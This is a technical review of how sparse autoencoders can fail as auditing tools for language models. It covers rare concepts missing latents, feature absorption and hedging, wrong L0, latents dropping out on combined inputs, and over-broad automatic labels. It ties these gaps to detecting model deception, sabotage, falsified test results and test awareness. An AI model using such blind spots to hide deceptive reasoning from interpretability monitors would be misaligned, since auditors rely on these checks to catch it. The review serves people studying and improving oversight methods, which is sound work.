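| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | a little under once per 12 million |

The widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so its frequency threshold was about 11 times lower. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. They speculate that Zipf's law may explain the pattern. If the $n$-th most common concept has a frequency of roughly $1/n$, a dictionary that covers the $n$ most common concepts includes concepts with frequencies down to about $1/n$.

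The count of live latents is uncertain at this level of rarity. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent that has an independent one-in-10-million chance of firing on each token would have about a 37% chance of being counted as dead.

The 60% figure could also be too high or too low. The test would have missed a borough's latent if it ranked sixth on the last token or had a poor description. The test also did not measure recall, so it could have counted a latent that had a fitting description but fired on only some mentions of its borough. A concept without its own latent can still show up in the SAE's output through a combination of broader latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

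### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's error is the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Anthropic's three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Some of this error presumably comes from features that have no latent, some comes from the L1 penalty, which shrinks the latents that fire, and some may come from structure that no set of sparse directions can capture. An auditor therefore cannot work out how many features are missing from the size of the error alone.

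A small reconstruction error does not show that an SAE has captured rare features. Suppose a feature occurs once per million tokens and accounts for 10% of the variance on the tokens where it is active. Omitting it leaves only about one ten-millionth more of the total variance unexplained. An SAE could lack a thousand such features and lose only about 0.01% of the variance, which is too little to notice in the overall score.

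Looking at the error on individual tokens makes more sense, because an unusually large error could mean that the SAE has no latent for something that is present. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) caution in *Decoding Dark Matter* that an auditor cannot use such errors to distinguish one kind of rare feature from another. The auditor would know that the SAE had failed on a token, but not whether it had missed a sign of deception or an obscure place name.

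### Training an SAE for one subject

Muhamed and colleagues propose making a rare concept more common in the SAE's training data. They start from a small set of example texts, retrieve similar texts from a large corpus, and continue training a general SAE on those texts. This gives the concept a better chance of getting a latent without making the SAE wider.

In a test on physics, researchers started with about 9,200 tokens from physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text, and used the retrieved text to fine-tune an SAE with 16,384 latents for the small model Gemma-2b. They counted a token as covered if it was among the ten that at least one latent's direction most strongly promotes as the model's next output. The specialised SAE covered considerably more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE fine-tuned on the general corpus did, and the additional tokens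 were often physics terms. This shows that more latents point towards rare words, but not that they fire whenever the corresponding concept comes up.

Muhamed and colleagues tested SAEs on a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. The classifier relied heavily on gender because its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. They switched off the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with one specialised on biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards narrowed the gap to half a percentage point (89.0% against 89.5%).

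They also deliberately created a coverage gap by keeping only 4,096 of the general SAE's 32,768 latents. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and fine-tuning the reduced SAE on biographies raised it to 78.8%. In the full-width comparison, the specialised SAE had 908 latents above a small activity threshold, compared with 602 for the general one, and it explained variance that the general SAE had left in its error. So an SAE could represent at least part of that error once it had suitable data. However, gender is a common concept, so this experiment provides little evidence about concepts that occur once in millions of tokens.

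A second proposal changes the loss instead of the data. The ordinary loss averages over the $N$ examples in a batch, whereas the *tilted* loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. When $t$ is close to zero this is the average, and when $t$ is very large it approaches the worst loss in the batch. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 9, the average is 3, but with $t = 1$ the tilted loss is about 7.6, and the fourth example supplies 99.9% of the weight in the next training step. Rare concepts tend to be where a general SAE does badly, so this draws latents towards them.

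The tilted loss lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error in a very small test, which used an SAE with 64 latents on a model with one million parameters. The latents it produced were also broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, which suits someone who wants to catch more possible cases and is willing to check for false positives.

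Specialising an SAE by either method requires examples of the concept, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE specialised with unrepresentative examples could still miss it. Repeated training on the examples themselves made the physics SAE worse on physics text in a different format, which suggests that it had partly learned the examples' format. An auditor can therefore use these methods to look for a known kind of misconduct, but they are much less useful for finding misconduct that nobody has thought of.

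### Scoring latents against human annotations

More recent evidence comes from images in which people have marked the concepts present. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two public collections. CUB contains bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

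For each concept, the study looked for the latent whose firings had the highest F1 against the human annotations. Because a concept may be spread over several latents, it also tried groups of up to three. The procedure picked one latent, removed the images it accounted for, and looked for another that fit the remaining images, stopping early if the group's F1 no longer improved.

A wider dictionary has an unfair advantage in such a search, since the best of 4,096 random latents will fit a list of annotations better than the best of 128. Klotz and colleagues therefore ran the same search on an untrained SAE of the same width and subtracted its score:

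$$\Delta\text{MatchScore} = \text{MatchScore} - F_{1,\text{untrained}} .$$

The untrained score rose steadily with dictionary width on both collections and for both image models, so without the correction, part of a wide dictionary's apparent gain in coverage would be due to chance.

Every trained SAE scored well below a linear probe trained on the annotations. The image models' outputs therefore contained information about the attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in a single latent or small group of latents.

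Klotz and colleagues report one clear failure on a rare attribute. None of the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this to the small number of such birds in CUB. That is plausible, but it is a single example, and the SAE had 256 latents, fewer than the number of attributes. They did not plot scores against frequency, so the study supports the relation that Anthropic found but does not measure it again.

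A coverage gap can exist even where latents are active. In another example, the latents matched to "orange upperparts" also fired strongly on birds that were orange underneath, so they seem to have picked up the colour but not its location. Someone looking for the specific attribute could easily have mistaken these latents for the right ones.

### What wider dictionaries cost

The obvious remedy is to add latents, but the computation needed to train an SAE rises with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, then learning concepts that are ten times as rare takes ten times the latents and ten times the data, and so about a hundred times the computation. Dead latents increase the computation further.

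Many of the latents added in a wider SAE also represent concepts that the narrower SAE already covered. One "San Francisco" latent in Anthropic's narrowest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. An auditor using the widest SAE to catch every mention of the city therefore has to check eleven latents instead of one.

Evidence conflicts on whether extra width makes the latents themselves worse. Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to change one attribute, such as a bird's breast from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's output for the bird photographs, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 improved with width. Klotz and colleagues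 recommend moderate sizes.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by contrast, reports better recovery at greater width. Its SAEs had up to 131,072 latents and worked on embeddings, a language model's vector summaries of whole texts. Average F1 on known categories of place names, species and word beginnings was highest at the two largest widths, for both broad and narrow categories. The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. These SAEs were trained on 90 million texts, while the bird collection is small enough that some wider SAEs reconstructed new bird photographs less accurately than narrower ones, a sign of overfitting. Extra latents probably help when there is enough data to train them, but data on rare concepts is scarce.

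### How many examples a test needs

Rarity also makes it hard to test whether a latent works. If a concept occurs once per million tokens, an auditor has to search about 15 million tokens to collect 15 examples of it. Some researchers who test how reliably latents fire leave out the rarest ones because they have too few examples. Rare latents are also less likely to reappear in another dictionary.

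The auditor needs a separate detector to find the examples, because the latent itself would find only examples on which it fired, and the measured recall would be 100% regardless of the true recall. Even a detector with a false alarm on only one token in 100,000 would produce about 150 false alarms over 15 million tokens, alongside at most 15 real examples, and a person would have to sort them.

Fifteen examples do not prove much. If a latent's true miss rate is $q$, the probability that it makes no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

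$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate compatible with the result | Tokens to search at one example per million |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 18% | 15 million |
| 30 | about 10% | 30 million |
| 300 | about 1% | 300 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 3 billion |

If 300 trials produce no misses, they support only the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. A single miss raises the bound to about 1.6%. The trials must also be independent. 300 sentences from ten documents are not, because a latent that fails on one sentence in a document will often fail on the next.

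Writing the examples, or having a language model write them, takes much less work than finding them, but the bound then applies to texts like the written ones. For example, an invented confession of sabotage may be much more explicit than anything a model would produce while committing sabotage.

### Absence claims about rare concepts

Before treating a latent's inactivity as evidence that a concept is absent, an auditor needs to show that the dictionary can detect the concept. This requires a positive control, which is a set of texts that definitely contain the concept and on which the right latent should fire. Anthropic's completeness test was a control of this kind, and about 40% of the London boroughs failed it. When a concept fails, the lack of an active latent for it is not evidence that the concept is absent.

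When a concept passes, the absence of firing puts an upper bound on how often the concept occurs. If a latent has a recall of 90% and never fires in 10 million tokens of a model's ordinary output, then by the same rule of three, and assuming that occurrences are independent, the concept appears on fewer than about one token in 3 million. That might be enough to rule out a habit such as flattery, but not a behaviour that a model would show once in a billion tokens, or only in response to a trigger absent from those 10 million tokens.

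The control also has to match the claim. An auditor can test whether an SAE detects discussions of deception, because such texts are plentiful, but the latent that responds to them may not respond when the model itself is deceiving someone. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing about lies from lying. An auditor can't assemble control texts for the broad claim that a model has no hidden goal of any kind, because that would require a list of every possible goal.

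## Features that occur together

A latent can pass a positive control and still miss a whole class of cases that the control texts left out. The calculations so far treated misses as independent, but many of an SAE's misses follow a pattern because some features occur together. For example, a text about a poodle is always about a dog, and training can use this to lower the loss.

### Absorption

Suppose a parent feature ("dog") occurs on 25% of inputs and a child feature ("poodle") on 5%, always together with its parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, so two latents fire on every poodle. Another dictionary reconstructs the inputs equally well. Its "dog" latent fires only on dogs that are not poodles, and the direction of its "poodle" latent is the sum of "dog" and "poodle". Only one latent fires on a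 poodle, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the "dog" latent fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall is 80%, although its precision is 100% and its direction is exactly right.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a small SAE on four features with these frequencies. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the second dictionary when one feature could occur only with its parent.

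They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The parent latent reads the direction $f_p - \delta f_c$ and adds $f_p$ to the reconstruction, while the child latent reads $f_c$ and adds $f_c + \delta f_p$. When both features are present, the parent latent has the value $1-\delta$ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

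$$(1-\delta)\,f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c .$$

This is perfect for every $\delta$. The average total activity, which the L1 term penalises, is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{parent alone}} ,$$

and in the example it falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The proof lets the child's decoder column grow longer, which most SAEs don't allow. With columns of length one the total falls only to about 0.27, so the incentive is weaker but has the same sign.

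In general, the parent latent's recall is one minus the share of the parent feature's occurrences in which an absorbing child is also present. If a parent feature had ten mutually exclusive children, each present in 8% of its occurrences, and all ten had absorbing latents, the parent latent's recall would be 20%. A wider dictionary has latents for more child features, so the parent latent can fail to fire in more cases.

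Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly in the toy experiment, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 on an input with both features at full strength. It did not fire at all if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at about two thirds of its usual strength. An auditor who raises a latent's threshold to remove false alarms would also remove many of these weakened firings.

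### The first-letter tests

First letters are a convenient test of absorption in real models because they are easy to check. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b prompts consisting of a word followed by "has the first letter:", and recorded the activations on the word. They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters, then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. They repeated this for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs matched the probes' F1.

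One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

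Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before switching it off. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE had preserved it, but an auditor watching the "starts with S" latent would have concluded that the information was absent.

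*A is for Absorption* measures how common absorption is by looking for words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for that letter fired. It counts such a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction had some similarity to the probe. The absorption rate is the share of correctly classified words that were absorbed. The paper reports absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. These rates are probably too low because they leave out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or where the main latent still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, since by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

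First letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word has one and any latent for a particular word could absorb it. We don't know how often absorption affects a concept like deception, but a positive control could fail to reveal it. For example, a "deception" latent could fire on all 300 control texts and still miss every case of falsified test results, if those cases have their own latent and don't appear in the control texts.

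An auditor who has trained a probe for the concept can partly avoid this problem by adding up how much all the active latents contribute to the probe's direction, rather than checking whether one latent fires. On "short", that sum would include the part of "starts with S" that the other latent carries. Training the probe requires labelled examples, however, and an auditor with a working probe may not need the SAE to detect the concept.

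### Feature splitting

In ordinary *feature splitting*, unlike absorption, a broad latent in a narrow SAE becomes several narrower latents in a wider one. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and upper-case "L". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues count a split when giving a classifier one more latent raises its F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting does little harm if the auditor can find all the narrower latents, because together they still cover the concept, but the auditor may also need the broad category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general.

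Some splits probably happen because the feature isn't a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the names of the months lie roughly on a ring in the language model Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to month names, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the group's activation on those names.

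The geometry explains why so many latents are necessary. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle and only one latent may fire at a time. To reconstruct every position to within 10% of the radius, the SAE needs 32 latents spaced around the circle, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number. If more latents may fire at once, a handful can reconstruct the circle exactly. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under an L1 penalty, adding directions beyond those few can still lower the loss.

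Further splitting can't always separate a child feature, such as "poodle", from its parent, such as "dog". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of activations on which it is present. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a group of latents that must all fire picks out a convex region, which has no dents or holes. If some activations for other dogs lie between the activations for poodles, any such group that selects all the poodles also selects those other dogs, however wide the dictionary is.

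### Hedging

An SAE that is too narrow to give each feature its own latent has a different problem. Suppose it has only one latent, the parent occurs alone on 15% of inputs and with its child on 5%, and both features have strength 1. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error then combines the parent with some of the child.

Let the latent's direction be $w = \cos\theta\, f_p + \sin\theta\, f_c$, with no bias terms. The best reconstruction of an input $x$ is its projection onto $w$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (w^\top x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs, this is

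$$E(\theta) = 0.15\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta) .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{0.15} = \frac{2}{3} ,$$

so $\theta$ is about 17 degrees. The latent's cosine with the parent is 0.96, and with the child 0.29. Pointing exactly at the parent would give an error of 0.050, while the tilted latent has an error of about 0.035, which is 30% lower.

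Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this in training. In one experiment, the parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. The same formula predicts that the child's share of the latent should be 0.24 times the parent's, and in the trained SAE it was about a quarter. Raising the L1 penalty made no difference. The child occurs only when the parent does, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

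Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two features were merely more likely to occur together, a single latent mixed them, although a strong enough L1 penalty could prevent it. When they were less likely to occur together, the latent took on a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't prevent this. Positive correlation can therefore cause false alarms, because the latent may fire on the second feature alone, while negative correlation can cause misses, because the second feature partly cancels the first.

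Widening the SAE to one latent per feature solved the problem for features that were only correlated, but for parent and child features it replaced the problem with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fewer active latents | Lower reconstruction error with too few latents |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
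| More severe in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |
| Effect on the parent latent | Exceptions in its firing rule, but the right direction | Both its firing rule and its direction include another feature |

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for hedging in real SAEs by training them on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents, and training for another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs without the extra latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old directions changed along the new ones, and subtracted the change along random directions.

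The change was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest size tested. In one SAE, a single added latent responded to CSS style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. This would be expected if the old latent had been hedging. The tests used models with at most about two billion parameters, so the amount of hedging in SAEs for much larger models is unknown.

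### The wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it allows too few or too many latents to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* makes this claim in its subtitle, "Incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features in sparse autoencoders", where L0 is the number of latents active at once.

Suppose an SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time, and features A and B each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%. If each latent matches one feature exactly, the SAE fails to reconstruct one of the features whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the B latent 32 degrees towards A lowers the error to 0.038. The B latent then fires whenever both features occur, so the A latent fails to fire on half of the inputs that contain A.

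If two latents may fire on every input, pure latents reconstruct everything perfectly, but so do many mixtures. For example, one latent could point along A − 0.2B and the other along B − 0.2A. Both would then fire whenever either feature is present, so the "B" latent would fire on 30% of inputs although B occurs on only 20%, and its precision would be 67%. A TopK SAE's reconstruction loss doesn't favor the pure latents over these. Inputs containing A or B have 1.33 active features on average, and a budget that averaged 1.33 latents over those inputs would rule out both kinds of mixture.

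In the first-letter tests, as on artificial data, precision was better at a low L0 and recall was better at a high L0. A rare letter such as "z" had its highest F1 at the lowest L0, while other letters did best at around 30 to 50. An SAE has one overall L0, so a setting that suits common features may not suit a rare one that the auditor cares about.

### Features that never occur apart

If two features always occur together with strengths in a fixed ratio, no choice of width or L0 can separate them, because their combined contribution to the activation always points in the same direction, as it would if there were only one feature. The hedging formula agrees: the best angle rises to 45 degrees, halfway between the two features, as the share of inputs with the parent alone shrinks to zero. Two accounts of what the model represents then predict identical activations, so no loss based on reconstructing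 those activations can be used to tell which is correct.

If the features' strengths vary independently, the activations contain some information about the separate directions, but a sparse code can still be misleading. *Feature Hedging* mentions earlier work in which an SAE might learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle". Other researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder of the first and split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent for a combination is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the combination as a single feature.

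Features that occur together complicate claims about test awareness. If every honeypot prompt in the SAE's training data also reads like artificial text, one latent may stand for both "this is a test" and "this looks artificial". More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help. The auditor would need realistic tests and artificial-looking text that is not a test, and the SAE's training data would need to include such examples for it to learn separate latents. Equally good dictionaries may also divide the same features differently, so a second training run may not produce the same latents.

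### Latents on combined inputs

Auditors often treat the list of active latents as an inventory of what is in the text. If the list were an inventory, adding something to a text would add latents without removing any. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by comparing the latents active on a combined input with the union of those active on its parts.

Write $S_{AB}$ for the latents active when features A and B are both present, and $U$ for the union of those active on A alone and B alone. The study used three measures:

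$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_{AB} \cap U|}{|S_{AB} \cup U|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S_{AB} \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S_{AB} \cap U|}{|S_{AB}|} .$$

For example, suppose A activates latents 1, 2 and 3, B activates 4 and 5, and together they activate 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Latent 3 disappears and latent 6 is new. Recall and precision are both 80%, and the Jaccard score is 4/6, or about 67%.

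On artificial data with 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, all three scores were typically between 0.8 and 1.0. Narrow SAEs trained on ten features lost some of the expected latents but rarely added unexpected ones, so recall fell while precision stayed close to 1. With 500 to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the scores were poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were features, and rose sharply as the two numbers became comparable. These tests favoured the SAEs because the features occurred independently, without the correlations and hierarchies that cause absorption and hedging.

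A high score also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has separated the features. In another test, very narrow SAEs sometimes scored high, and Bolik and colleagues suggest this could be because many different inputs activate the same few latents. If A, B and their combination all activate the same latent, the union matches perfectly, but the latent can't distinguish A from B.

On real language models, Bolik and colleagues measured the loss of latents instead of calculating these three scores. They took sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Of the latents active on the noun in the plain sentence, they calculated the share that were no longer active on it in the longer one. In 200 such sequences, typically 20% to 60% of the latents disappeared. The share rose as they added adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The results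 were broadly similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A lost latent is not necessarily an error, because the model may represent "shovel" differently once the shovel has been described as yellow. In the Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters, up to about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. Around 80% of these were close to their firing threshold on the noun when they disappeared, and only a few were strongly negative. The design of the SAE can also force losses. A TopK SAE that already has its maximum number of latents active on the noun has to drop one for each one it adds.

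Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed trends similar to those of other SAEs. However, the SAEs designed to reduce absorption were for Gemma 3 models, while the others were for GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of SAE from the effect of the model.

A latent that fires on a short, plain example of a concept may not fire when the same concept appears alongside other details. This is another reason to use control texts that resemble the texts the claim is about.

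### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Absorption becomes worse in wide SAEs and hedging in narrow ones, so changing the width only exchanges one problem for the other. Matryoshka SAEs combine both, and their loss is a sum over the nested dictionaries, which have sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S_m \right) ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty.

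The parent and child from the first example show why this reduces absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent latent. If this latent does not fire when the child is present, the dictionary reconstructs nothing on those 5% of inputs, and its average squared error is 0.10. If the latent fires whenever the parent is present, the error is 0.05. The lowest error, about 0.038, comes from tilting the latent 13 degrees towards the child, so the inner dictionary removes the incentive for absorption but introduces one for hedging.

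*Feature Hedging* proposes giving each nested loss its own weight. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the direction that the parent latent reads, while hedging adds some, so the right weight might make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave almost perfect latents. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2b, the study made each inner level's weight a fixed multiple of the next level's and trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better sparse-probing and TPP scores than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, while absorption stayed low. SCR scores were better at higher multiples, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. TPP and SCR later proved unreliable as measures of overall quality, so the probing result is the better evidence. A single weight can't always balance every parent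 and child, because the right balance differs between features.

These gains involve a tradeoff, since Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly on SynthSAEBench. Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, which gives each feature a group of directions instead of one, also reduced absorption on GPT-2 at a matched budget, but it too reconstructed activations less accurately. The tradeoff may be worthwhile for an auditor, because accurate reconstruction is only weak evidence that the latents are right. But a larger reconstruction error also means that the latents represent less of the activation.

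## Accuracy of feature labels

A wrong label can mislead an auditor even if the latent fires consistently. A large SAE has too many latents for people to label, so a language model writes the labels and another model, or sometimes the same one, checks them. The check compares the label with the latent's firings on a small set of test texts, and the choice of those texts determines which mistakes it can reveal.

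### How language models write and score labels

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a pipeline that is typical of current practice:

1. They sorted documents by how strongly each one activates a latent, then sampled ten from across the range, including documents that do not activate it at all.
2. They cut each document down to a snippet around its most active token, and marked every token whose activation exceeded 10% of the latent's maximum.
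3. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the snippets and wrote a label of at most 20 words.
4. The same model then read only the label and 50 documents, and predicted how strongly each document activates the latent. The label's score was the rank correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

In its main test, one study on detecting AI-written text used only latents whose labels scored above 0.7, so that people could inspect the detector's decisions.

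Other pipelines differ mostly in the last step. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the three usual tests. In *simulation*, the second model predicts the latent's strength on each token. In *detection*, it predicts only whether the latent fires anywhere in a text. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the latent fires on marked tokens in a text.

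Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* that, for latents that respond to a single language, median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give 0.50. The predictions' precision averaged 0.85 and their recall averaged 0.64.

The recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.85 measure how well the label predicts the latent's firings, but an auditor wants to know how well the firings indicate the concept named in the label. The recall means that the second model, using the label, failed to predict 36% of the firings. If it applied the label correctly, those firings would be false alarms for an auditor. The precision means that the latent fired on 85% of the test texts that seemed to fit the label. In ordinary use it could miss more than 15% of such texts, because firing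 texts are much more common in a test set than in ordinary text.

### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a latent fires on the name "Tom" only when it follows "Hello", but its label is "the name Tom". A detection test might ask a second model to use this label to predict which texts the latent fires on, given 50 where it fires and 50 random texts where it doesn't. All 50 firing texts contain "Tom", so the second model gets them right. If only one text in 10,000 contains "Tom", the random texts almost certainly contain none, so the second model gets those right too. The label then scores 100% even though it leaves out the "Hello" condition.

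Now suppose that "Hello" comes before "Tom" in 5% of the texts that contain the name. If 100 texts in a million contain "Tom", the latent fires on five of them, and an auditor who trusted the label would conclude that the other 95 don't mention Tom. The test could have revealed the problem if its 50 non-firing texts had all contained "Tom" without "Hello". The second model would then have predicted that the latent fires on all 100 test texts, and its accuracy would have been 50%, no better than guessing.

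The same test does catch labels that are too narrow. If a latent fired on every greeting and its label was "Hello Tom", the second model would fail to predict most of the firings. Easy test texts therefore favour broad labels. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) credits Ma and colleagues with formalising this bias and proposing tests that include non-firing texts similar to the firing ones. These texts are hard to choose because whoever builds the test has to guess which details might affect whether the latent fires.

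A label that is too broad weakens claims that a concept is absent more than claims that it is present. If a latent labelled "deception" fires only on deception in crime novels, its firings still involve deception, but its failure to fire on a model's own reasoning is no evidence that the reasoning is free of deception.

### Do latents fire on texts like their own examples?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's *sensitivity*, the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples, without using labels. For each latent they collected 15 examples from two million tokens of text: the ten strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each example consisted of the active token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples and wrote ten new texts with the properties they shared.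 The paper estimated sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which the latent fired.

In early trials they also gave the writing model an automatic label for the latent. This made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general and imprecise, so the "Tom" problem does occur in practice.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma-2-2b. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents, of which 2,061 passed their filters. Most of these had high sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly with label score (0.24). Among the 1,347 latents with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. A good label score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent will fire when it should.

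Some of the 82 latents are probably included by chance, because ten texts give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. Latents were also less likely to fire when the model that wrote the texts put the relevant word near the start, which may explain three of the eight well-labelled latents that had a sensitivity of zero.

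The obvious objection is that the new texts might not have been similar enough. To check this, raters compared 102 texts with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New texts on which the latent did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real activating examples | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
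| New texts written for a different latent | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 non-firing texts was rated "unrelated", which is good evidence that most of the misses were real. But the samples are small. With 24 real examples, the 83% figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 93%, so the two kinds of text could differ by more than the observed four points. At least one rater was also an author of the study.

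Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. Among 29 SAEs from Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 at about 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 at about a million. The pattern remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents fire. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active at once, which matches the results on artificial data. They report the same decline in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka. These SAEs were smaller, however, and their filtered averages for Gemma-2-2b were about 0.98 at every width. Absorption, which gets worse with width, would produce such a decline, but they didn't test for the cause.

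The averages apply only to latents that passed two filters. The first removed latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens. The second removed latents that fired on fewer than 90% of their shortened excerpts. The second filter alone excluded an average of 35% of latents in the smaller SAEs. In Gemma Scope, it excluded from 51% of latents at the narrowest width to 79% at the widest.

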